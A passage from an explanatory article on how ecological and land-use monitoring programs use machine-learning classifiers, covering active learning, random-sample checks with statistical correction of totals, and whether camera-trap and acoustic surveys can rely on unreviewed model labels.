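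Dumoulin and colleagues also simulated several selection rules on recordings that already had labels. For rare sounds, sending the expert the highest-scoring clips rather than uncertain ones often worked best, because the first difficulty is finding clips that contain the bird. For more common sounds, a mixture of clips from across the range of scores worked better. They recommend combining the two approaches when nobody knows in advance how common the sound is.

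### Land-use maps

Mapping is also shifting toward frozen models. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), a small classifier on frozen satellite embeddings separated cropland from other land in Maine with about 93.7% accuracy. On one block of land, it agreed with two human interpreters 95.3% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the government map that had supplied its training labels. The study did not use active learning, but it suggests that a good pretrained model can compensate for some errors in its labels.

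Kumar, Nambiar and Bodani (2026), in *Dynamic Class-Aware Active Learning for Unbiased Satellite Image Segmentation*, tested active learning on land-cover images, which are slow to label because every pixel needs a class. Ordinary rules for choosing images by the model's uncertainty tend to favor images dominated by common classes. To counter this, the researchers measured how well the model mapped each class after each round and gave more weight to uncertainty about the classes it mapped badly.

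The researchers started with 500 labeled images and added 50 in each of 20 rounds, for a total of 1,500 out of 3,800. They scored each class by dividing the overlap between its predicted and true areas by the total area the two cover together. The average score across classes was 0.664, compared with 0.670 when all 3,800 images were labeled and 0.642 for ordinary active learning with the same number of labels. For bare land, which covers 1.5% of the area, the score was 0.248, slightly above the 0.217 with full labeling. Both bare-land scores are too low for a planner to rely on either map to find bare land.

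The main comparison also has no result for 1,500 images picked at random, which would have shown how much the selection contributed. The method also needs another 250 labeled images to measure the classes after each round, and the researchers do not count these when they say it uses 40% of the labels.

Choosing satellite images at random can work as well as choosing them by the model's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Guided Edge Learning for Deep Image Regression in Remote Sensing* (2026), which estimates quantities rather than classes from images, an established uncertainty method called BALD did no better than random selection. In one test, random selection reduced the error faster.

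The loop also assumes that an expert can label whatever the software selects, in any order and at about the same cost. That is reasonable for someone labelling images on a screen, but Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping on a Budget* that it rarely holds for labels collected on the ground. Togo's agriculture ministry surveys about 2,000 households a year and has to plan the whole survey before the first answers come in. Remote households also cost more to reach. In those conditions there is only one round, so the problem is deciding where to send surveyors, given what each trip costs. Betti and colleagues developed methods for that problem.

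### How much labeling does the choice of examples save?

McEwen, Zhang and Stowell reviewed 164 studies of active learning and machine learning for biodiversity monitoring. Just seven of them contributed to the review's average for label reduction, which showed that active learning needed 64% fewer labels than random choice. The largest reduction was 89%. Reductions of that size would help almost any monitoring program, but seven studies with different species, models and targets give little basis for predicting what a new project would achieve.

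Several studies in the review found that some selection rules gave no advantage. Kholghi and colleagues compared seven selection strategies on long environmental recordings, and the margin rule never beat the baseline. Moller and colleagues, who also reported the 89% saving, found that an uncertainty rule did worse than random choice for much of the run. Kath and colleagues found that a rule based only on diversity needed as many labels as random choice. Each of the rules that failed used a single criterion, while the largest gains came from rules that combined uncertainty with variety.

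A 2026 competition allows a cleaner comparison. McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026), in *BioDCASE*, gave every entrant the same frozen model, the same small classifier and a limit of 500 labeled clips for each of four sound collections, three of birds and one of Antarctic whales. Entrants could vary only how they chose clips, including the batch size. Seven teams submitted ten entries, and the organizers added four standard selection rules. The score averages the classifier's performance over the whole run, so early improvement counts.

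| Selection rule | Score | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.507 | +26% |
| Core-set (variety only) | 0.464 | +16% |
| Margin (uncertainty only) | 0.408 | +2% |
| Random choice | 0.401 | |
| Lowest-ranked entry | 0.393 | −2% |

The winning entry, described in *Adaptive Diversity-Uncertainty Active Learning with Redundancy Control for Bioacoustic Event Classification* (Dubus, Magaldi and Gros-Martial, 2026), selected examples for variety alone until the classifier's confidence was fairly high, then also gave weight to uncertainty. It avoided near-duplicates throughout. Its advantage over random choice was 67% for birds in California's Sierra Nevada but only 8% for the whales. Two of the ten entries scored below random choice.

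The choice of rule matters a great deal, and plain uncertainty, the default in applied projects, was barely worth the effort here. The competition also did not measure how well the classifiers would work at a new site, because test clips could come from the same recordings as the training clips.

### An expert who is always right

In the competition, as in most of the research, software stood in for the expert. The recordings already had labels, and the software revealed a clip's label whenever a rule selected that clip. Researchers call this simulated annotator an "oracle". It responds immediately and without fatigue, and its labels are correct by definition.

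People are slower and less reliable, particularly with items selected by uncertainty rules. A clear call takes seconds to confirm, but a faint or overlapping one may need long study, and real annotators sometimes skip such cases or mark them as uncertain. In the competition, clips selected by the margin rule contained about 31% more labels than randomly chosen clips because more animals were calling at once. A limit of 500 clips doesn't account for the extra time the margin-rule clips would probably take to label.

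Human labels also contain mistakes. When experts in the Gorongosa project rechecked confident predictions that disagreed with labels from students and volunteers, most of the predictions were right. One picture labeled "warthog" showed no warthog but did show a vervet monkey that people had overlooked. A wrong label can do more damage than usual in an active learning project, because the classifier may have only a few hundred labeled examples, and the choice of what to label next depends on them.

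The calculation also usually omits the labels needed to test the model. Examples chosen because they are difficult cannot show how accurate the model is on ordinary data, so a program needs a second, representative set. The studies in the review mostly took that set from an existing benchmark and did not count the work of labeling it. McEwen, Zhang and Stowell conclude that few if any studies counted the full labeling budget.

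Suppose a project needs 1,000 training labels if it picks examples at random, but 360 if it uses active learning, a saving of 64%. If it also needs 500 labels for testing either way, the totals are 1,500 and 860, and the saving falls to 43%. If the examples picked by active learning also take twice as long to label, the saving falls to 19% of the expert's time. That would still be useful, but perhaps not enough to justify the specialist software, which few monitoring programs have built into the tools they already use.

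Real use is less common than the number of papers suggests. Of the 66 studies the review sorted by species group, 20 described an applied deployment, mostly for land mammals and birds. None dealt with bats, although bats are among the animals researchers monitor most heavily by sound.

The experiments are good evidence that experts can train a useful model with far fewer labels if they choose the examples well. We learn much less from them about who is accountable for the model's answers afterward. On Wildlife Insights, each picture that a person has checked carries that person's name. In a system like the one at Gorongosa, nearly four in five pictures would keep the model's answer. The experts whose labels trained the model would never have seen those pictures, so nobody could reasonably hold them responsible for a confident mistake. The studies did not test whether an agency would notice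 such a mistake, or whether a person affected by it could get it corrected. Leaving those questions open may be acceptable for a map of where waterbucks live, but not for a deforestation alert that can make a farmer lose a loan.

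## The case for checking a random sample and correcting the totals

Experts at Gorongosa checked a random sample of 1,000 of the model's confident answers. Because the sample was random, the error rate they found is also an estimate for the pictures they did not check, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. That puts the number of mislabeled pictures between about 46,000 and 66,000.

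Advocates of sampling would have experts spend their time mainly on checking random samples of a model's outputs. Agencies mostly report totals and averages, such as the hectares of forest lost in a year or the share of sites where a bat lives. Nobody can check every output behind those figures, but a sample is enough if every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Analysts can then use the experts' answers to estimate how far off the model's total is, including what the model missed, and correct it.

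### Why labels chosen for training mislead

A project that used its existing labels from active learning instead of a random sample would misjudge the model's error rate, because active learning favors difficult cases. Suppose a model mislabels 40 of 100 blurry pictures and 18 of 900 clear ones, so its true error rate is 5.8%. An expert labels 80 of the blurry pictures and 20 of the clear ones. On average, 32.4 of those 100 labels will contradict the model, so its error rate will appear to be about 32%.

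Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* how weighting can remove this bias. In the example, each blurry picture in the sample stands for 100/80 = 1.25 pictures, and each clear one stands for 900/20 = 45. The 32.4 errors in the sample are made up of 32 in blurry pictures and 0.4 in clear ones, so the weighted total is 32 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 45 = 58 in 1,000, which is the true rate.

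In real active learning the chance of selection changes after every label, so their formula is more complicated. It multiplies the model's error on the m-th labeled item by

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

Here N is the number of items in the pool, M is the number the expert labels, and q is the probability that the rule picked that item at step m. Under random selection, q equals 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. If the rule was more likely than random selection to pick an item, that item gets a weight below 1.

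The correction works only if every item still in the pool has some chance of being selected, meaning q is above zero. The usual margin and k-center rules always take the top-ranked items, so a wildcat that the model confidently calls a lynx may have no chance of selection, and no weight can correct for its absence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking an item at random some of the time, or turning the rule's scores into selection probabilities.

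Even then, the correction can be fragile. McEwen and colleagues point out that projects select items in batches, so the choices depend on one another, and that some weights become extreme. In the example above, the estimate is about 40 errors per 1,000 if the expert finds no mistakes among the 20 clear pictures, and about 85 if the expert finds one.

Weighting also doesn't always help with training. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, it improved a simple linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse or left them about the same. A large network tends to fit its training examples too closely, and the extra difficulty of the selected examples partly offsets that. A project can therefore train a network on unweighted labels but still need weights, or a separate random sample, to measure how well it performs. Farquhar and colleagues also examined 15 highly cited papers on active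 learning for images and found that two mentioned the bias from selecting examples and none corrected it.

### Dividing the expert budget

McEwen and colleagues divide the expert budget between training labels and validation labels (B = B_train + B_val). They advise programs to draw the validation set separately and to report the split.

The size of the validation set depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If about 90% of a model's reports are right, checking a random 100 of them gives a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points, and checking 400 gives about three. Getting the six-point margin for each of 20 species takes 2,000 validation labels, four times the 500 training labels that entrants in the bioacoustics competition could use for each sound collection.

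Some methods reduce the number of outputs experts need to check. In "active testing", software chooses the outputs whose labels will be most useful for measuring the model's accuracy, rather than those that will improve it most. Some versions signal when the margin of error is small enough for the expert to stop. Monitoring programs can also spread the checks across sites and seasons, since a model can be accurate on average and still fail in one place.

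### Correcting the area on a map

Suppose a map of a 10,000 km² region shows 200 km² cleared and 9,800 km² stable. An analyst picks 100 random points in each class and checks them against better images or by visiting. The analyst finds that 80 of the points mapped as cleared had been cleared, as had one of the points mapped as stable.

Let Aₕ be the mapped area of class h and Pₕ the true share of that area that was cleared. The true cleared area is the sum of Aₕ × Pₕ over the classes. The map gives each Aₕ, and the cleared share of the random sample in each class, pₕ, is an unbiased estimate of Pₕ. The sum of Aₕ × pₕ, called the stratified estimator, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the cleared area, however inaccurate the map is. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between random samples. For a class with nₕ sample points, it is Aₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)/(nₕ − 1)). For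 the total, it is the square root of the sum of the squared class standard errors.

| Map class | Mapped area (km²) | Points checked | Points really cleared | Estimated cleared area (km²) | Standard error (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 | 8 |
| Stable | 9,800 | 100 | 1 | 98 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 81 | 258 | 98 |

The map's 200 km² is too low by this estimate, even though a fifth of the clearing it shows is false. An agency that checked every reported clearing and nothing else would remove the 40 km² of false positives and publish 160 km², which is further from the estimated 258 km² than the original 200 km².

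But the estimate of 258 km² is very uncertain, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the single cleared point found among the 100 checked in the stable class. That result is compatible with a true cleared share of anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the map could have missed as little as 2 km² of clearing or more than 500 km². Checking another 900 points in the cleared class would barely change the total's standard error. If the analyst instead checks 1,000 points in the stable class and finds 10 cleared, the estimate is still 258 km², but the standard error falls to about 32 km².

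A small sample of the stable class can also miss clearing entirely, and the formula's standard error does not account for this. If 1% of that class was cleared, a random sample of 100 points will include no cleared points more than a third of the time. The calculation would then give 160 km² with a standard error of only 8, and the agency would publish a precise figure that is far too low. A common rule of thumb is that if n checks find no errors, the true error rate could still be up to about 3/n. Here that is 3%, or 294 km² of missed clearing.

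### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to write the same estimate is 200 − 40 + 98: the map's total, minus the false clearing, plus the missed clearing. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, build a general method on this idea. For an average, they take the model's average prediction over all N unchecked items and subtract its average error on n checked ones:

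estimate = mean of f over the N items − mean of (f − Y) over the n items

Here f is the prediction and Y is the expert's answer. Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the approach to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and their guarantees require no assumption about how the model works. The checked items must be a random sample of the same population, although the method can handle some kinds of domain shift. In the basic version, the model must also have been trained on other data.

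The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N). N is usually very large, so the width depends mainly on how much the model's errors vary. Suppose 10% of parcels are cleared and the model is wrong about 4% of them, half in each direction. With 400 checked parcels, the margin is about 2.9 percentage points without the model and 2.0 with it. If the model were wrong about 12% of parcels, its errors would vary more than the answers, and using it this way would widen the margin. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), gives the predictions less weight when they are poor.

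Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on deforestation in the Amazon between 2000 and 2015. They had trusted labels for 1,596 parcels, collected largely through expensive field visits, and predictions from a model that used satellite estimates of tree cover. In each of 100 trials, they treated a random part of the parcels as checked and hid the labels of the rest. Using the predictions without correction gave a narrow interval that missed the true share of cleared parcels. The corrected interval contained the true share and was narrower than an interval based on the checked labels alone.

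Rejecting the hypothesis that there had been no deforestation took 21 labels with the model's help and 35 without it, or 40% fewer. This helps where each label may mean a trip into the forest, but the test is very easy because nobody doubts that the Amazon lost trees in those years. An agency that wants to know whether clearing rose by 10% would need many more labels, with or without the model. The target is also the share of cleared land across the sampled locations, as *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) makes clear for its own version of the example, so the result is not an estimate for the whole Amazon.

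Cross-prediction also uses every label for both training and validation. The software divides randomly drawn labels into ten parts, trains a model on nine, measures its errors on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. On the deforestation data, cross-prediction gave narrower confidence intervals than ordinary prediction-powered inference, which had to set aside some labels for training.

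Further refinements have brought smaller gains. *PPI++* performed almost the same as the original method on the deforestation data because the predictions were already very accurate. With 800 labels, *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) produced intervals 9% narrower than those from *PPI++*, roughly the same gain as adding a fifth more labels.

### Bats and partly checked recordings

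Estimating occupancy from sound recordings is harder than estimating an average, because a single false positive can cause an empty site to be recorded as occupied. If software wrongly reports a bat species on 5% of nights at sites where the species does not live, four nights of recording will produce at least one false report at about 19% of those sites.

In *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence*, Banner, Irvine and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of handling software errors in bat surveys. Surveyors can ignore the errors, have an expert confirm every night on which the software reports the species, or check some nights and use a model that estimates the error rates along with occupancy. Each checked night has one of four results: the software reported nothing, or its reports were all right, all wrong, or mixed. The model uses these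 results to estimate how often the software reports a bat correctly and how often it does so by mistake, then applies those rates to the unchecked nights.

The researchers simulated surveys of 84 sites with four nights each, using values from real bat data in Oregon. Ignoring the errors consistently made occupancy look too high. Checking half the nights gave reasonable estimates, and checking some nights at every site generally worked better than checking all nights at fewer sites. With only one checked night per site, or with checks at only a quarter of the sites, the software often failed to produce a usable estimate.

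How the expert chooses recordings within a night also affects the error rates. Many surveyors start with the clearest calls and stop once they are confident that the bat was there. This confirms presence efficiently, but the error rates then apply only to the clearest calls. Banner and colleagues recommend checking all the recordings attributed to the species or a random sample of them.

In *Coupling validation effort with in situ bioacoustic data improves estimating relative activity*, Stratton, Irvine and colleagues (2022) used a survey of 17 bat species at 55 sites in British Columbia. Unusually, an expert had reviewed every recording to which the software gave a species name. This let them hide some of the expert's labels at random and test how many a model needed. They tried nine levels of checking, three times each, and 16 of the 27 attempts failed to produce a stable result. The lowest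 level that worked every time was checking half the nights at every site, which still meant reviewing an average of 34,211 recordings.

This saves much less checking than the word "sample" suggests. The failures were mostly for rarely recorded species, because the randomly chosen nights contained too few of their calls. Stratton and colleagues suggest instead setting a quota of randomly chosen recordings for each species, but their model could not use one because it needed complete nights. The software was right more than three-quarters of the time for every species, so a less accurate classifier might need even more checking.

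A model that works with individual recordings can use such samples. *Leveraging an observed-data likelihood improves the use of machine learning labels* (Oram, Banner and colleagues, 2025) combines expert and machine labels in one such model. For a recording that no expert has checked, the model's formula adds up the probabilities of all the ways the machine label could have arisen. Suppose 80% of recordings come from little brown bats, which the software identifies correctly 90% of the time, and 20% come from long-legged bats, which it labels as little brown bats 13.5% of the time. The probability of the label "little brown bat" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.747, and about 3.6% of the recordings with that label are actually of long-legged bats.

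In the more common approach, the computer repeatedly draws a possible species for each unchecked recording as it fits the model. In simulations based on real data, the new formula ran faster and gave more accurate estimates when experts had checked only a small set of recordings.

### Estimating how often a bird calls

*All thresholds barred* (2024) applies stratified sampling to bird sounds to estimate call density, the share of five-second clips that contain a species' call. Counting the clips above a classifier score threshold gives the wrong share unless the classifier is perfect, so the method uses no threshold. Instead, software sorts all the clips by score and divides them into four groups, usually the lowest 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and the top 12.5%. An expert then listens to 50 random clips from each group.

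Suppose the clips are split into four groups holding 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the total. An expert listens to 50 clips from each group and hears the bird in 0, 1, 5 and 40 of them. The call density, or estimated share of all clips that contain the bird, is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.125 × 0.80, or about 11.8%. The published method also adds 0.1 to each group's counts of clips with and without the bird, so that a group with no calls in the sample does not get an estimate of zero. It then simulates many possible values to find a 90% interval.

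In recordings from five places on the island of Hawaiʻi, the intervals for the whole study contained the density measured by full annotation for two of three species and were slightly too high for the third. The estimates used 200 checked clips for each of the two forest birds and 800 for the ʻuaʻu, an endangered petrel whose calls occurred in only 0.9% of clips.

Applying the results of the whole study to one site worked less well. The ʻamakihi, a honeycreeper, was in about 24% of clips at one site and 75% at another, so a clip with a given score was more likely to contain a real ʻamakihi call at the second site. One shortcut assumed that this likelihood was the same everywhere, and it reported birds at sites that had none. Another assumed that real calls had the same spread of scores everywhere, and its figures were often too high. For the petrel, 97.5% of clips from the windy summit of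 Mauna Kea fell in the top group, apparently because the classifier had learned to associate wind with the bird. Checking clips from each site separately avoids these problems, but a survey with many sites and species would soon run out of expert time.

Some abundance models let the share of real detections vary by site. In *Integrating automated acoustic vocalization data and point count surveys* (2020), people listen to a small subset of the detections, for example 10%, and the model sets the share of real detections at a site to δN/(δN + ω). N is the number of birds at the site, δ is the number of real detections per bird, and ω is the number of false detections. If δ and ω are both 5, half the detections are real at a site with one bird, and 90% are real at a site with nine.

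### When a random sample finds too little

*A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to count against random checks. The team made recordings at 58 sites in Belize to detect black howler monkeys and confirmed them at 32 (55%) after reviewing several thousand clips chosen in different ways. Checking ten random clips per site found monkeys at only five sites and gave an occupancy estimate of 26%. Checking the same number of clips, but choosing the highest-scoring one from each of ten days, found them at 21 sites and gave an estimate of 57%.

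The result is a good reason to search the top-scoring clips when the call is unmistakable and the classifier is good, since one real howl is enough to show a site is occupied. But the 26% estimate used only the random clips and ignored the classifier's scores for the rest. When the researchers used another model to combine the same random checks with the scores, they estimated 61%, much closer to the confirmed share.

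A more serious problem for the sampling approach is that the models that allow for false positives depended heavily on the analyst's choices. With a very low score threshold, one such model estimated occupancy at 16% when reviewers checked a random sample of predictions and 97% when they checked the top-scoring ones. An agency with only one of those estimates might not realize how wrong that estimate was.

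### A corrected total does not correct the map

The estimate of 258 km² does not help a farmer whose field the map wrongly shows as cleared. The analyst knows that about 40 of the 200 km² mapped as cleared were not cleared, but can locate these errors only at the 20 sample points that turned out to be wrong. Similarly, the first sample located only one point in the 98 km² of clearing that the map missed.

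The sample shows that roughly a fifth of the mapped clearing is false, which is a strong reason for a bank to check the individual parcel before refusing a farmer a loan. The method is of little use to a local government that wants its own figure. If the 1,100 points in the larger sample were spread evenly over 50 municipalities, each would have 22, far too few to estimate a loss of a few percent.

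The other main objection is that all these methods treat the checker's answers as correct, although checkers make mistakes. When the event is rare, even a very good checker can distort the result. If the analyst in the map example mistakes 1% of stable points for clearings, the estimate rises by about 97 km², to roughly 355 km². Checking ten times as many points would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias. In the bat survey in British Columbia, the expert saw the software's label and changed it only when they had a reason to disagree, so the "error-free" labels may contain some of the software's mistakes.

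One remedy is to have several people label some of the same items and estimate their errors too. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024) does this with 3,997 clips from a Finnish citizen-science platform, labeled by 46 people who each heard only some of them. The model estimates how reliable each person is for each species, and using these estimates to combine their answers can substantially improve the labels. This approach requires paying for more than one opinion on the same clip, from a budget that already has to cover training and validation.

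## The case for using model outputs without routine review

Even the sampling methods need experts to label hundreds or thousands of outputs before an agency can publish a figure. Some ecologists argue that many camera-trap surveys can skip this labeling too. If checking the pictures barely changes a survey's occupancy estimates, it mainly delays the decision.

Reviewing images by hand can cause long delays. Software can remove blank pictures, which often make up 60–70% of the total, according to Washington State Magazine. In a survey of 1.8 million images, that would still leave 540,000 to 720,000 to check. Miao and colleagues estimated that a trained expert needs about 200 working days per million images, so checking the rest would take one expert 108 to 144 working days.

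*Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, published in 2021, describes an early test of the idea in Central Africa, using a model that recognizes 26 kinds of forest mammals and birds. On images from 227 new camera stations, the model's labels could give results equivalent to those from expert labels. However, the researchers compared occupancy and daily activity for only four species, which is too few to say much about other animals.

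### Occupancy in Washington, Montana and Guatemala

Daniel Thornton and colleagues at Washington State University and Google published a much larger test in the *Journal of Applied Ecology* in 2026. They ran images from expert-labeled surveys through SpeciesNet without anyone checking the output, then compared the statistical models built on each set of labels. Dan Morris, a co-author who helped create SpeciesNet, told Washington State Magazine that the aim was to see whether the ecological conclusions "would end up being basically the same", rather than to get every image right.

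AcademicJobs' *WSU's AI Revolution*, a secondary account of the paper, reports that the Washington survey had about 1.8 million images from 638 cameras, Glacier National Park in Montana had about 1.7 million from 263, and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala had about 280,000 from 326. The team studied mammals heavier than one kilogram.

MegaDetector cropped the animals from the pictures, and SpeciesNet classified each crop. Software then applied confidence thresholds of 50%, 85% and 95%, and replaced doubtful species names with broader groups. It removed species whose known range did not include the study area. It also smoothed the labels across each sequence of pictures, so that one mislabeled frame in a series of deer would not produce a record of another animal.

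The team fitted multi-species occupancy models to both sets of labels. These models estimate occupancy and detection for all species together, using data from common species to inform the estimates for scarce ones. Despite roughly 20% misclassification, the two sets of occupancy estimates differed by an average of 0.03 to 0.07, and detection rates differed by less than 0.02. The two sets agreed on the direction of an effect, such as whether a species becomes more common at higher elevations, in 83–97% of cases. The university puts the overall agreement at 85–90%.

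These are strong results for a general classifier, but a small average difference can still matter for rare species. A difference of 0.05 matters little for a deer that lives at 60% of the sites, but it could double the estimate for a cat that lives at 5% of them. Agreement on direction is also a weak test, because two unrelated models would agree about half the time by chance. An agency that skipped the expert labels could not tell which of its results were among the 10–15% that differ.

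Agreement was weaker for rare species, such as the margay (a small spotted cat), and for animals that look alike. The software could mistake domestic goats for mountain goats. AcademicJobs lists bobcats and lynx as a difficult pair but also reports that the AI accurately modeled both species' distributions in Washington. Both could be true if most of the confusion happened at sites where both cats live. Managers of the threatened Canada lynx should still check the lynx results separately before relying on the average.

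Processing took about a week instead of the usual six months or more. According to The Applied Ecologist, the main benefit would be to national and international programs, which could move much faster from photographs to decisions. The time saved depends on the rest of the schedule, since in many surveys somebody still has to walk to each camera and collect the memory card. The university notes that many other uses of camera-trap data still need human review, and that the study covered only a small subset of the species a camera may photograph.

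### Which measures survive a worse classifier

Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, tested how inaccurate a classifier can get before the ecological results change. They used expert-labeled images from 176 cameras in the Maasai Mara, a savannah in Kenya, and 148 in and around Bardia National Park, in the dry forest of Nepal. They trained classifiers on each collection and deliberately degraded them by mislabeling up to 50% of the training images or removing up to 99%. Each classifier labeled pictures taken at the same sites at other times, and the researchers kept only labels with a confidence score of at least 70%.

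Species richness, the number of wild species at each camera, was the measure least affected by flaws in the training data. It stayed close to the expert count when 10% of the training labels were wrong or half the training images were removed, because one correct picture is enough to put a species on a site's list. With more label errors, the counts were too low because fewer labels reached the threshold.

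Estimates of daily activity patterns depended more on the classifier's accuracy because they need many correct detections spread over 24 hours. The less accurate classifiers mainly made animals appear more active by day than they were.

For occupancy, the result depended on the species. Expert labels showed that elephants and zebras in the Maasai Mara were more common farther from settlements, farmland and other human infrastructure, and classifiers trained on a tenth of the images found the same pattern. Grant's gazelle had almost as many training images as the elephant (543 and 549), but its results were unreliable. The expert labels gave little evidence that it responds to infrastructure, while many of the classifiers indicated that it clearly prefers sites nearby. Thomson's gazelle, which looks similar and had ten times as many training images, did show that preference, so the classifiers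 had probably confused the two species.

In Nepal, the classifiers recovered the higher occupancy of chital deer and grey langurs inside the park, but never the higher occupancy of nilgai outside it. Nilgai, a large antelope, had only 185 training images. Expert labels showed that sambar, another deer, was also more common inside the park. The standard classifier missed this difference, but some of the badly degraded ones detected it. Bevan and colleagues traced this apparent success to false positives, because the worse classifiers labelled a wider range of other animals as sambar. Tests that compare only the final estimates are therefore limited, since a correct estimate can come from wrong identifications.

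The comparison also left out species with fewer than 20 expert-labeled test images, along with birds, domestic animals and some groups of similar species. That cut the number of categories from 47 to 20 in Kenya and from 29 to eight in Nepal. The results therefore don't include the rarest animals, which classifiers tend to identify least accurately.

### Deer, badgers and rabbits at Doñana

*Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) compared two classifiers with volunteers on images from Doñana National Park in southern Spain. Three mammal experts supplied the reference labels for 51,588 images from 35 cameras. The volunteers worked on Zooniverse, an online platform, where an animal picture normally needed five matching answers. One classifier, EfficientNet, was trained mostly on local pictures. The other, DeepFaune, is a ready-made model for European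 wildlife.

EfficientNet could process about 777,600 images a day, compared with 1,528 for the volunteers. The volunteers had higher precision for every class of animal, while the classifiers had higher recall at night for four of the five animal groups. The researchers fitted occupancy models to 30 days of data from each set of labels. The table gives the median occupancy across the park for three groups.

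| Animals | Test images | Expert labels | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 13,073 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Badger | 129 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Rabbits and hares | 439 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Deer live almost everywhere in the park, so there are very few sites without deer where a false positive could do harm. Rabbits and hares are scarce, and DeepFaune's labels more than tripled their apparent occupancy. This could seriously mislead a manager about the endangered Iberian lynx, which feeds mainly on rabbits and would seem to have prey across most of the park.

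DeepFaune's labels gave a median badger occupancy fairly close to the expert figure, but they showed little of the variation with habitat. Occupancy ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 over most of the park with expert labels, but only from 0.66 to 0.73 with DeepFaune's. Missed pictures probably don't explain the difference, since both classifiers found a much larger share of the badgers than the volunteers did.

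The researchers ran DeepFaune at 0.25, the lowest confidence threshold it allows. A careful analyst would probably set it higher and remove some of the false rabbit identifications. However, *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring* (2023), a study of jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns, found that misclassified images led to wrong occupancy estimates even though the classifier was highly accurate, and that a 95% threshold did not reliably help.

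### How errors pass into the estimate

A classifier's misses do relatively little damage if they are random. Suppose a camera has a 40% chance of recording a resident deer in any one week, and the classifier misses the deer in a fifth of those weeks. The weekly chance of a detection falls to 32%, and the chance of no detection in five weeks rises from about 8% to about 15%. An occupancy model allows for the lower detection rate, so its estimate becomes less certain but not systematically too low.

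The basic model does not allow for false positives. Suppose a survey has one camera at each of 200 sites, each camera takes 500 animal pictures, and the classifier wrongly labels one picture in 5,000 as a rare cat. Only about 20 of the 100,000 pictures will be wrong, but about 9.5% of the sites without the cat will have at least one of them. If the cat lives at 10 sites, about 18 false sites bring the total to 28, so the cat appears to occupy 14% of sites instead of 5%. For an animal that lives at 120 sites, the same error rate adds fewer than eight sites and raises the share from 60% to 64%.

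Fitting the occupancy model can make the inflation worse. False positives tend to produce sites with a single detection, as a hard-to-detect animal would. The model may then estimate a low detection rate and count more sites as occupied on the assumption that the cat was there but went undetected.

A classifier can label most pictures correctly and still give an occupancy model many false detections. Animals often trigger a camera many times in one visit, and the model counts all pictures of a species at one site in one week as a single detection. If 90 correct pictures come from nine site-weeks and 10 wrong ones come from 10 others, the classifier's precision is 90% for pictures but only 47% (9 out of 19) for the detections that enter the model.

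Santoro and colleagues compared the effects of the two kinds of error by simulating surveys of 200 sites over five survey periods. They varied how widespread and how detectable the species was, and varied precision and recall between 50% and 100%. Precision had about 23 times as much effect as recall on the error in the occupancy estimate. When precision was low, the estimates had larger errors for species that were easier to detect. This partly follows from the design, because the researchers fixed the share of detections that were false, so more detections meant more false ones.

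Those simulated errors fell at random across the sites, but real errors often cluster, which can hide a species' habitat preference. For example, mountain goats might live at 60% of high sites and 10% of valley sites. If the classifier wrongly reported them at a random 10% of the sites without them, the figures would become 64% and 19%, and the preference for high ground would still be obvious. But if all the false reports came from domestic goats grazing at 60% of the valley sites without mountain goats, the valley figure would rise to 64%, the high sites would stay at 60%, and the preference would no longer show in the data. Removing species reported outside their known range would not help, because mountain goats do live in the region.

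Errors can also cluster by time of day. If an animal is equally active by day and by night, but the classifier finds 90% of the animal's daytime pictures and 60% of its nighttime ones, 60% of the detections will fall in the daytime. Occupancy estimates would hardly change, but a study of whether animals avoid people by becoming nocturnal would reach the wrong conclusion.

### When agencies can skip routine review

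The case for skipping routine review is strongest for common animals that do not resemble anything else in the area, and it requires a classifier that covers the local fauna. *Is conservation AI ready?*, a study of automated identification in Colombia, warns that an animal missing from a model's list of labels may be recorded as the most similar species on the list, unless the software can leave it unidentified. In *Which camera-trap images to review?*, Tabak (2026) found that where SpeciesNet covered the local fauna, occupancy estimates from its unreviewed labels differed from those of a full review by an average of 0.06 to 0.12. However, the model missed Canada lynx and nyala, an African antelope, and the average error in Malawi was 0.24.

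A monitoring program with a past season of expert labels can test this. Analysts can run the classifier on the old pictures and compare the estimates for each species, repeating Thornton's experiment on the local animals. They should also check some of the identifications, in case an estimate is right for the wrong reason, as with the sambar. For species that fail the test, experts can keep reviewing the identifications, or analysts can correct the estimates using a checked sample. Analysts would need to repeat the test for a new classifier version or a different region.

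Skipping routine review also requires that the question concern a pattern across many sites. An estimate of how lynx occupancy changes with elevation can still be sound if a few photographs are misidentified, provided the errors are scattered. But a single error could change a decision about whether a road may cross a particular valley if the software has reported a lynx there in only one photograph. Somebody can check that photograph in a few seconds, so the argument about months of delay does not apply.

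## The case for letting landholders contest the map

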